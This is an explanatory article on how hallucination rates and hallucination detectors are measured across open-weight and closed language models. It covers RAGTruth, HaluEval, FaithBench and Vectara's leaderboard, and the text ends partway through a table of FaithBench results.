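# Hallucination rates across open-weight language models, and why benchmarks need to cover more model families

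## What a hallucination rate measures and how detectors are tested

A hallucination is fluent text from a language model that is false or that the source given to the model does not support. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one of the likely ones. This procedure does not check statements against the facts, so the model can state a wrong date as fluently as a correct one.

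A model's hallucination rate is the share of its outputs that people, or another model, judge to be hallucinated. Models from different developers have different rates and make different errors, but researchers have mostly tested hallucination detectors on a few popular models, chiefly Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Whether the results apply to other models depends on what researchers count as a hallucination, how they collect examples and how they score a detector.

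### Two kinds of hallucination

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of hallucination benchmarks, distinguishes faithfulness (agreement with a supplied document) from factuality (agreement with the world). Failures of faithfulness are easiest to see in summaries. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a news article about a company, TechCorp, whose quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. A summary stating that TechCorp beat expectations contradicts the article. A model can also add to its source without contradicting it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, a date that may be right but is not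 in the reference text.

A model can make factual errors without being given a source document. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model produced a different title, with a different university and year, and none gave the correct title or year. DeepSeek-V3 also gave three wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

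Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays before any further training. Later training could teach it to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know. But most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses scores better. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore have quite different hallucination rates if one abstains more readily.

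An answer can be factual without being faithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", its answer is true but unfaithful. Bang and colleagues also propose leaving factual error out of the definition of hallucination. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. The answer "Tokyo" is wrong but consistent with the training data, so it is not a hallucination under their definition.

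This narrower definition makes sense because outdated facts and invented ones call for different remedies. But it is hard to apply, since outsiders seldom know what a model's training data contained. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and by asking about things that do not exist. Many other datasets compare the output with a document or a reference answer, so they count both kinds of error as hallucinations.

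### Open-weight models and their families

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) calls a model open-weight when its developer releases the trained weights for anyone to download and run. He calls a model open source only if the developer also releases the training data and code. Closed models such as Claude run only on machines that the developer controls or approves, and outsiders use them through an application programming interface (API).

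A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a name, a design and much of their training. Most families come in several sizes. For example, the third generation of Llama includes models with 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, usually written 3B, 8B and so on. An 8B model fits on a single graphics card, while the 405B model needs a server full of them.

Lambert lists five developers of open-weight models first: Meta (Llama, and more recently Muse), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). Other families include Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron, the models of MiniMax and the French company Mistral, and Olmo from the research institute Ai2, which also publishes its training data. Amazon released Ergo, its own open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro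 led all open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen, on 3 December, matching a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For Ergo, which led the American open-weight models, the equivalent gap was 177 days.

Hallucination research relies on open weights because some detectors need a model's internal states, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. Developers of frontier closed models do not expose these, as Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*. Downloaded weights also stay fixed, so another laboratory can rerun the experiment on the same model. However, researchers typically have to host the model themselves, as *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) notes of internal-state methods in general. This favours small models, and a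 family with only very large releases is likely to go unstudied even though anyone may download it.

### How researchers build a dataset

To build a hallucination dataset, researchers choose prompts and models, generate outputs and label them. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing detectors, took its prompts from 17 existing datasets, which range from trivia questions to summaries, mathematics and computer code. Each chosen model responded to the prompts, and a separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, labelled each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention.

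The labelling model is given a list of acceptable answers and, where the source dataset supplies them, known wrong ones. In one worked example from its instructions, the question is who is the richest person not to have finished high school. The acceptable answers include Amancio Ortega and the wrong ones include Bill Gates, so the response "Bill Gates" gets the label "hallucination". Li and colleagues drop abstentions before scoring any detector. Their labels are cheap and consistent, but any mistake in the reference answers or in the labelling model's judgement carries over into the labels.

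People can do the labelling instead, but this costs more and annotators can disagree. Belikova and Rykov examined a dataset in which several annotators had marked the hallucinated stretches of the same texts. They compared 6,280 pairs of markings that differed, and in 22% of them one annotator had marked a shorter stretch inside the other's longer one. Other datasets label the whole response or each separate claim in it. The choice of unit also affects hallucination rates because it helps determine the denominator, and the same model can have a low rate over one denominator and a high rate over another.

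Belikova and Rykov call a dataset natural if it collects whatever errors a model makes on an ordinary task, semi-natural if it provokes real errors, for example by withholding the passage that a question depends on, and synthetic if it contains errors that somebody inserted on purpose. Only natural data can yield a hallucination rate that resembles the rate in ordinary use, since whoever builds a synthetic dataset chooses its share of hallucinations.

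Choosing which models to test is a sampling decision, just like choosing prompts, but it gets less attention. Ten thousand answers from one Llama model amount to a single observation of language models in general. More prompts make the estimate for that model more precise but don't improve estimates for other models. Adding a Llama model of another size helps, though probably less than adding a model from another developer, because the two Llama models share much of their training. In the dissertation example, a dataset built on ChatGPT alone would contain only one of the three invented titles, so a detector developed on it would have had no exposure to the other two.

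### What detectors work from

A detector scores how likely each output is to be hallucinated. Researchers sort detectors by what they need from the model that generated the output: text only (black-box), token probabilities (gray-box) or internal states (white-box).

SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, uses only the text a model produces. It asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the other answers support the original one. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned and to vary its answer when it is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday. The method works on any model, including closed ones, but it misses an error that the model repeats every time.

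Semantic entropy refines the same idea. It first groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the French capital" fall together, and then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

H = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

Here p(g) is the probability of group g. If five answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If they split into groups of three, one and one, H is about 0.95 (with natural logarithms). The usual version takes the probabilities from the model, which makes it a gray-box method. A text-only version, which Goldshtein and colleagues describe, counts how many answers fall in each group.

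**Token probabilities.** Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own words. For an answer of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give a perplexity of about 1.16. If the last probability drops to 0.1, perplexity rises to about 2.40, and the detector rates the answer as more likely to be a hallucination. Many commercial APIs return token probabilities, so the method also works on some closed models.

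Perplexity can mislead because a low probability doesn't always indicate uncertainty about the fact. Goldshtein and colleagues point out that a model that splits its probability between "big" and "huge" can produce the same numbers as one that splits it between "big" and "small", although only the second split reflects uncertainty about the fact. Perplexity also misses errors to which the model assigns high probability.

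A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal states as input. To build one, researchers run labelled answers through the model, record the numbers that a chosen layer produces, and train the classifier to tell hallucinated answers from correct ones. SAPLMA, one of the best-known probes, works this way.

Probes can detect signs of error that do not appear in the text, but each probe uses numbers specific to one model. Two models may produce lists of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the 200th number in one list has no fixed relation to the 200th in the other. Belikova and Rykov describe internal-state methods as often specific to one architecture, layer or saved version of a model. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) says that a detector trained on one model family may need recalibration for another.

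### Scoring a detector with AUROC

The usual metric for a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated output a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Some papers report it as a percentage.

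Suppose a detector scores five outputs. Two are hallucinated, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three are correct, with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes six pairs of one hallucinated and one correct output:

| | Correct, 0.7 | Correct, 0.3 | Correct, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinated, 0.9** | right order | right order | right order |
| **Hallucinated, 0.4** | wrong order | right order | right order |

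The detector orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

If correct outputs become ten times as common, with the same scores as before, there are 2 hallucinated outputs and 30 correct ones. That makes 60 pairs, of which the detector orders 50 correctly, so the AUROC is still 5/6. But the hallucination rate has fallen from 2 in 5 (40%) to 2 in 32 (about 6%). The rate depends on how many outputs of each kind there are, while AUROC measures only how well the detector's scores separate the two kinds.

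This makes AUROC convenient for comparing detectors on models with different rates, but it doesn't measure what share of a detector's alarms are right, which a user would care about. Suppose the detector raises an alarm at any score above 0.35. Among the original five outputs, it raises three alarms, and two are right. Among the 32 outputs, it raises twelve, and still only two are right, even though its AUROC is the same.

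AUROC also stays constant only while the scores within each group are distributed the same way, and a change of model can alter that distribution. Goldshtein and colleagues tested LOS-Net, a detector that uses only token probabilities, on answers to HotpotQA questions from three open-weight models, training it separately for each. Its AUROC was 0.71 on Mistral's Ministral 3, 0.74 on Google's Gemma 4 and 0.80 on Llama 3.2. Their own detector, GURI, which also uses the identities of the candidate tokens, reached 0.77, 0.84 and 0.86. LOS-Net's AUROC was 0.09 higher on Llama than on Ministral, which is close to GURI's largest gain over LOS-Net on any one model (0.10). The three models also differ in size, with 8, 12 and 3 billion parameters respectively, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of family from that of size.

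## RAGTruth: from datasets built on one vendor's model to six models from three

In early 2023, researchers had little suitable text for testing hallucination detectors. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, found no standard dataset, so they made one with OpenAI's GPT-3. They picked 238 subjects from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, and had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about each one from memory. Annotators judged 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences entirely hallucinated, 33.1% partly wrong and 27.0% accurate, which gives a hallucination rate of 73%.

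Manakul and colleagues also found that GPT-3's own token probabilities helped identify false sentences in its text. Detection was noticeably worse when they used Meta's LLaMA to compute the probabilities for the same sentences.

### Natural and induced errors

GPT-3's errors in the biographies are natural, because nobody asked for them. Most of the errors in the next widely used dataset, *HaluEval*, are induced, meaning that a model wrote them on request. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) collected 35,000 examples for it, all with text from OpenAI's ChatGPT. For 30,000 of them, split equally between question answering, dialogue and summarisation, they gave ChatGPT a task with its correct output and asked for a plausible but false alternative. ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each output and chose the more convincing one. In one demonstration in the prompt, the question is which highway gives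 access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the false one is U.S. Highway 70.

The other 5,000 examples are ordinary ChatGPT replies to user requests, and human labellers found hallucinations in 977 of them (19.5%). The researchers started from 52,000 requests, sampled three replies to each, and kept the requests whose replies differed most, because they expected more hallucinations there. The 19.5% is therefore not ChatGPT's rate on typical requests. The filter also relies on the same signal as SelfCheckGPT, so the examples probably under-represent errors that ChatGPT repeats every time.

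Induced errors are easy to collect, but they may be poor training data for a detector. A model that writes "Highway 70" on request has been given the right answer, so its internal states need not resemble those of a model that makes an error unprompted. The false answers can also differ from the true ones in style. HaluEval's prompt allowed a false answer to be about five words longer than the right one, which could more than double the length of "U.S. Highway 60". *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports length patterns in HaluEval's answers.

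*PARALLAX* (2026) tested how well a detector can score using such differences alone, with a baseline whose only input was a numerical summary of the answer's text. On four datasets that supply ready-made answers, including HaluEval, its AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.98, and the baseline accounted for 81% of the variation in the other detectors' scores. A detector's high score on HaluEval may therefore reflect how ChatGPT writes false answers on request.

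Both datasets remain in use. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) compares detectors on the WikiBio passages, and *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on 21,000 HaluEval examples. Other researchers keep HaluEval's questions but collect new answers. *CHORD* (2026) uses ChatGPT's false answers only to help label the new ones. The OpenHalDet benchmark of Li, Fang and colleagues pairs prompts from HaluEval and RAGTruth with responses from newer Llama and Qwen models.

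### Six models and three tasks

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, set out to collect natural errors on a larger scale and from more than one developer. They focused on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and a model answers from them. They used six models:

- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, in their June 2023 versions
- Llama 2 from Meta, in its 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions
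- Mistral-7B-Instruct from Mistral

Each model answered 989 everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described 1,033 businesses from Yelp records and customer reviews, and summarised 943 news articles. Each gave one response to each of the 2,965 prompts, for a total of 17,790 responses. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out that a model that hallucinated in its one response might not do so in most other attempts at the same prompt.

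Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated words in every response. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of marked spans, and a third review settled large differences. The annotators also sorted each span by whether it conflicted with the source or lacked support there, and by whether the problem was evident or subtle. In one answer, a model gave 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the best period for 3D ultrasound pictures, while the source gave 24 to 30. The annotators marked this as an evident conflict.

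Two labelling rules affect the rates. RAGTruth counts a true statement as a hallucination if the source does not support it. It also counts statements that treat an empty field in a Yelp record as "no", such as writing that a restaurant has no outdoor seating when that field is blank. Niu and colleagues observed that only some of the models often did this, so the rule raises those models' rates more than others'. They tagged both kinds of span, so other researchers can recalculate the rates without those spans.

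### Hallucination rates by model and task

The table gives the share of responses with at least one marked hallucination, calculated from the counts that Niu and colleagues published.

| Model | Questions (989) | Business descriptions (1,033) | Summaries (943) | All (2,965) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 26.3% | 5.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4 | 4.2% | 28.1% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 61.8% |
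| Llama 2 13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% | 65.9% |

(GPT-4's rate on questions assumes 42 hallucinated responses. Niu and colleagues print 48 for this entry, but their row and column totals both imply 42.)

Which OpenAI model hallucinates less depends on whether we count spans or responses. GPT-4 has fewer hallucinated spans than GPT-3.5 (485 against 533), but slightly more responses that contain one (406 against 401).

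Among the three Llama 2 models, the hallucination rate on questions and summaries falls with each step up in size, and the 70B model's rate on summaries is about half the 7B model's. On business descriptions, the 13B model does worst, with 2,803 hallucinated spans against 1,775 for the 7B model. Niu and colleagues ran the 70B model with its weights compressed to 4-bit precision, which may have changed its rate.

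Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B are about the same size, but neither is consistently better. Mistral's hallucination rate is 13 points lower on questions and 19 points higher on summaries. Size cannot explain a difference that changes direction with the task, so something else must matter, such as the models' training or the small changes that Niu and colleagues made to each model's prompts.

Mistral's 65.4% on summaries comes from a single model, so it shouldn't be read as the rate for the Mistral family. If RAGTruth had included only one Llama 2 model, the "Llama rate" on summaries could have been as low as 22.5% or as high as 46.0%, depending on the model chosen. Other Mistral models might vary as much. The comparison between closed and open-weight models has the same problem. OpenAI's two models have by far the lowest rates, but they are also the only closed models in the set, so the data cannot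 separate the effect of being closed from that of being OpenAI's.

Because the models hallucinate at different rates, a detector trained on RAGTruth gets most of its examples of hallucination from Llama 2, a single generation of one model family. Llama 2 models produced half of all responses but 64% of the hallucinated ones. Mistral 7B produced 25% of the hallucinated responses, and the two OpenAI models produced 11%.

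### Detectors trained and tested on RAGTruth

Niu and colleagues set aside 450 prompts and their 2,700 responses for testing detectors. They scored each detector by precision (the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated), recall (the share of hallucinated responses that it flags) and F1, which combines the two and is high only if both are.

RAGTruth first tested general-purpose models as judges. GPT-4-turbo, given the source and the response, reached an F1 of 63.4%. It caught 97.9% of the hallucinated responses, but more than half of the responses it flagged had no hallucinations. SelfCheckGPT, with GPT-3.5 doing the comparison, reached an F1 of 58.8%, and a method in which one model cross-examines another reached 49.4%.

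The best detector was a Llama 2 13B model that Niu and colleagues fine-tuned on the remaining responses. Its F1 was 78.7%, with 76.9% precision and 80.7% recall. Its F1 ranged from 59.1% on summaries to 88.1% on business descriptions. For finding the exact hallucinated words, its F1 was 52.7%, and it found evident hallucinations more reliably than subtle ones.

Later detectors improved on this with the same data. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained a much smaller model (396 million parameters) only on RAGTruth and reached an F1 of 79.2%. They list an F1 of 83.9% for RAG-HAT, a detector built on Llama 3 8B.

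Niu and colleagues report these scores by task but not by the model that wrote the text, and Kovács and Recski do the same. Niu and colleagues come closest to a breakdown in an experiment that used their detector to choose between two models' responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response with fewer detected hallucinations lowered the hallucination rate from 52.4% to 41.1% for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and from 9.8% to 5.6% for the two OpenAI models. The detector was therefore of some use on both pairs, but these results don't show its precision or recall on either, or whether a Llama-based detector judges Llama text better than other text.

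A breakdown by model matters because knowing which model wrote a response is already a strong clue to whether it contains a hallucination. Suppose a detector ignored the content and flagged every response from the four open-weight models and none from OpenAI's. Across all of RAGTruth, it would catch 89% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flag 49% of the clean ones, giving an F1 of 70% and an AUROC of 0.70. GPT-4-turbo, which did read the content, had a lower F1 on the test responses, although the comparison is rough because hallucinations are less common there. A trained detector could learn part of this shortcut from differences in writing style, which would raise its score when results are pooled over all six models.

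*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) breaks down results by the model that wrote each answer. Shen's method splits an answer into sentences and measures how closely each one resembles the retrieved passages. Hallucinated answers should score lower than sound ones. On average, they scored lower for the three Llama 2 models but higher for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B. Shen concludes that hallucinations differ in kind between model families.

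The evidence for this is weak. The average differences run from 0.007 to 0.038 on a scale about 1.3 points long, and the test responses include only about six hallucinated answers by GPT-4, judging by its overall hallucination rate. Shen's main evidence is that reversing the scores for the GPT and Mistral models raises the pooled AUROC from 0.556 to 0.669. But the AUROC was only 0.524 among Llama responses and 0.509 among the others. A pooled figure well above both must come largely from comparing responses across the two groups, so it probably reflects the Llama models' higher hallucination rates more than any ability to detect hallucinations.

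In one of Shen's examples, GPT-4 gave a hallucinated answer about cleaning under laptop keys that followed the passages' wording so closely that it got the highest possible score. This suggests that a detector that flags text unlike its source would miss such errors.

### Errors that the annotators missed

In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two attempts to relabel the test responses. The company Blue Guardrails had two annotators independently review 408 answers and summaries, and the number of hallucinated spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then relabelled nearly the whole test set. They used a language model to find responses where it disagreed with the original labels, and two team members reviewed those 1,546 cases by hand. They found 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses, including 676 in which the original annotators had marked no hallucinations.

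Many of the added errors are small. In one, an article reports that an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and the model writes "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another, a plaintiff named Joe Doe becomes John Doe. Generalisations that go further than the source are the largest group, at 39% of the added spans.

Niu and colleagues' own figures are also a sign that annotators may have marked fewer hallucinations in the test set. Llama 2 7B's rate is 51.8% there, compared with 61.8% in the full dataset, and Mistral 7B and the two OpenAI models also have lower rates in the test set. Niu and colleagues chose the test prompts at random within each task, so a ten-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

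LettuceDetect's precision rises from 80.4% on the original labels to 90.7% on Yu and colleagues' labels, but its recall falls from 78.1% to 54.5%. Some of its supposed false alarms were apparently real errors, but it also missed many errors that the original annotators had missed, as one would expect of a detector trained on incomplete labels.

It is harder to say how many errors the original annotators missed, since reviewers can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues were testing their own detector and looked mainly at cases that a language model had flagged. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used three language models to check 176 answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean. A Qwen model labelled 74% of them as hallucinated, a Llama model 78% and a Gemma model 98%. These answers may not be typical, because they come from a group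 in which 81% of the answers had hallucination labels. The spread between the three rates also shows that at least some of the models are unreliable judges.

In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) extended RAGTruth with responses from Mistral-Nemo-12B and two Qwen2.5 models, and used a larger Qwen model as a judge to label them. They checked 90 responses and found that the judge had caught many real errors, such as a made-up investigation by Alaska Airlines in a summary. But it was sometimes too strict. For example, it flagged cooking spray and cheese in a recipe whose source listed both. They considered the labels good enough for training.

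The judge's labels are not good enough for comparing hallucination rates. In the check, the judge flagged something in 28 of 30 answers to questions, while RAGTruth's annotators had marked only 29% of such answers. The newer models would look far worse than those in the table above, largely because a different judge had labelled their answers.

### Training on text from 2023

None of this has replaced RAGTruth, because human labels on individual words are expensive and rare. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public RAG dataset, to its authors' knowledge, with human labels detailed enough to test a detector token by token. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses it as a test set. *Turk-LettuceDetect* (2025) trains detectors on a Turkish translation of it, which still covers only the same six models.

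The models in RAGTruth are now more than three years old, and the dataset has no text from Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM. LettuceDetect's F1 of 79.2% comes from prompts it had not seen, but the responses came from the same six models that generated its training data. The score therefore measures how well the detector handles new prompts, but not how well it handles text from models not in its training data, which someone checking a 2026 model's answers needs to know.

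There are two reasons to expect worse results on newer models. First, their errors may look different. If they resemble GPT-4's more than Llama 2's, a detector trained on RAGTruth will have trained on few similar examples, because GPT-4 wrote only about 5% of the hallucinated responses. Second, when hallucinations are rarer, a smaller share of a detector's alarms are correct. If a detector catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, about nine in ten of its alarms would be correct at Llama 2 7B's hallucination rate on questions, but only about one in four at GPT-4's.

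Some researchers, including Bar-Shalom and colleagues, have updated the set by having newer models answer the old prompts. *LUMINA* (2025) uses a different extension, for which other researchers added labelled responses from Llama 3 8B to the test set. These responses show how well a detector works on a newer model, but the Llama family already dominates the training data.

Researchers could also use the original data to test a detector on an unseen family, by training it without any Llama 2 responses and then testing it on them. That would leave 2,760 hallucinated responses for both training and comparison, 71% of them from one Mistral model.

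## FaithBench and the Vectara leaderboard: when a detector produces the rate

People labeled every response in RAGTruth. A leaderboard that adds models as developers release them can't wait for that, so it needs an automatic judge. Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, has run a widely cited leaderboard of this kind since 2023. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025), whose authors nearly all worked at Vectara, reports that the leaderboard covered more than 130 models by 2025.

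### How the leaderboard works

Vectara asks each model to summarize the same articles. In the prompt, Vectara tells the model to use only the information in the article, to infer nothing, and to stay under a fifth of the article's length. A detector called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) then scores each summary against its article from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the article fully supports the summary. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

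The denominator of the hallucination rate includes only the articles that the model summarised. A model could therefore lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, so Vectara also publishes an answer rate. Tamber and colleagues point out that a model could also avoid hallucinations by copying sentences from the article. The leaderboard would not penalise this, because it does not score how useful a summary is.

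Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives an example of a summary whose label depends on the detector. The source passage, about the film *Boyhood*, names neither a director nor a writer, but the summary names both. The open version of HHEM-1.0 scored the summary at 0.98, which counts as clean, while HHEM-2.1 scored it at 0.26, which counts as hallucinated.

The original dataset had about 1,000 articles, with a median length of 217 words. By late 2025 the top models' rates had bunched together, so Vectara replaced the dataset with more than 7,700 unpublished articles of up to 32,000 tokens. The new articles cover fields such as law, medicine and finance, and about half are complex texts, such as a passage from a processor's reference manual. Vectara also changed the prompt, and the leaderboard now uses a commercial version of HHEM. Rates from the old and new leaderboards are therefore not comparable.

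Rates rose sharply on the new articles. At launch, Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4, had rates not much higher. Two other open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, had rates above 10%.

CodingFleet (2026) copied the leaderboard's figures in May 2026. GLM-5 had a rate of 10.1%, Qwen 3.5 Flash 10.5% and Kimi K2.6 10.8%. Two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell in the same range, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

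With 7,700 articles, a rate near 10% has a margin of sampling error of about 0.7 points either way, compared with about 1.9 points for 1,000 articles. The larger dataset doesn't reduce the error from the detector's own mistakes, which can be larger than the gaps between these models.

### How a detector's errors change the rate

A detector makes two kinds of error. It misses some hallucinated summaries, and it flags some clean ones. Its sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of hallucinated summaries that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean summaries that it flags. The leaderboard counts every flag, right or wrong, so

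observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the false-positive rate is 5% for two models, A and B, but the detector is better at recognising A's errors:

| | True rate | Sensitivity | Correct flags | False flags | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 10% | 80% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| **Model B** | 12% | 50% | 6.0% | 4.4% | 10.4% |

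Model B hallucinates more but ranks better. More articles would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

If the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate were the same for every model, the leaderboard could still rank models correctly. The observed rates would be wrong, but they would rise and fall with the true ones as long as the detector flagged hallucinated summaries more often than clean ones. Whether the ranking is correct therefore depends on how much the detector's errors vary from model to model, which a single accuracy figure does not measure.

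Small differences between models in the detector's false-positive rate can also change their ranking. At a true hallucination rate of about 10%, a false-positive rate 0.8 points higher for one model adds about 0.7 points to its observed rate. That would account for the whole gap between GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6.

### What Vectara has published about HHEM's errors

Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares HHEM-2.3, the version the leaderboard used at the time, with the freely downloadable HHEM-2.1-Open. On RAGTruth's summaries, HHEM-2.3 had a sensitivity of at least 75.8% at every article length tested. HHEM-2.1-Open's sensitivity never exceeded 37.7%, even though its training data included RAGTruth's training set.

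For TofuEval-MeetingBank, a set of meeting summaries, Vectara reports both sensitivity and balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's sensitivity and the share of clean texts it leaves unflagged, so the false-positive rate can be calculated from the two figures. The last column below applies the formula to a model with a true rate of 10%.

| Detector | Source length | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed rate if the true rate is 10% |
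|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | under 4,608 characters | 34.5% | 7.6% | 10.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | over 4,608 characters | 66.8% | 9.6% | 15.3% |
| HHEM-2.3 | under 4,608 characters | 58.6% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| HHEM-2.3 | over 4,608 characters | 73.2% | 1.2% | 8.4% |

HHEM-2.3 is clearly the better detector, but it would still understate this model's rate. HHEM-2.1-Open, in the first row, comes closest to the true rate only because its errors cancel out. It misses about two thirds of the hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags a similar number of clean ones, so only a third of its flags are correct.

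HHEM-2.3's sensitivity differs by almost 15 points between shorter and longer sources from the same dataset. Its false-positive rate differs by 1.6 points, twice the difference needed to separate GLM-5 from Kimi K2.6. Every model on the leaderboard summarises the same articles, so article length alone would not favour any model. But a detector whose error rates vary this much with the kind of text may also respond to differences between models' writing.

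Vectara does not break these figures down by the model that wrote the summary. TofuEval's texts, like RAGTruth's, come from older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Vicuna and WizardLM, so the results don't show how often HHEM-2.3 misses an error by GLM-5 or Kimi K2.6.

Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it recommends both at the end of its announcement of the new leaderboard. However, Vectara's own researchers produced some of the strongest evidence against HHEM. Keeping the articles private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but also prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

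### FaithBench and its human labels

That evidence comes from *FaithBench*, for which Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had people label summaries from the original leaderboard. They wanted to cover more model families than earlier benchmarks had. Of the nine earlier benchmarks they list, eight include OpenAI's GPT models and five include Llama, but none include Qwen or Microsoft's Phi.

FaithBench covers ten models from eight families: GPT, Llama, Gemini, Mistral, Phi, Claude, Qwen and Cohere's Command-R. Six of the models are open-weight. Bao and colleagues generally chose the smallest model in each family's latest generation, because more people use the cheaper models. They included two sizes of Llama 3.1 to see what difference size makes.

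Five detectors first judged the summaries: HHEM-2.1-Open, Google's TrueTeacher and True-NLI, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo acting as judges. Bao and colleagues then kept 115 articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten models' summaries, rather than choosing articles at random. They reasoned that detectors can already find obvious hallucinations, so human effort should go to the disputed cases. After they removed articles with problems such as stray captions and advertisements, 75 articles and 750 summaries remained.

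Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect passages with one of three labels:

- *Unwanted*: the article contradicts the statement, or neither the article nor general knowledge supports it. If the article says that someone ordered a pizza, "the pizza is yummy" is unwanted.
- *Benign*: the article does not contain the statement, but common knowledge or reasoning supports it, such as adding that Tesla makes the Model S.
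- *Questionable*: readers might disagree, as when a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes becomes "almost 3 hours".

Two or three annotators labeled each summary, first alone and then together. Their agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, it reached 0.749 for telling clean summaries from unwanted hallucinations (on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but was lower when the other two labels were included. The final label for each summary was the most severe one any annotator had given it, which raises the rates.

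The table shows the share of each model's 75 summaries with a hallucination, under three definitions.

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | Any label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% | 54.7% | 68.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% | 66.7% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
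| Phi-3 mini | 65.3% | 74.7% | 80.0% |
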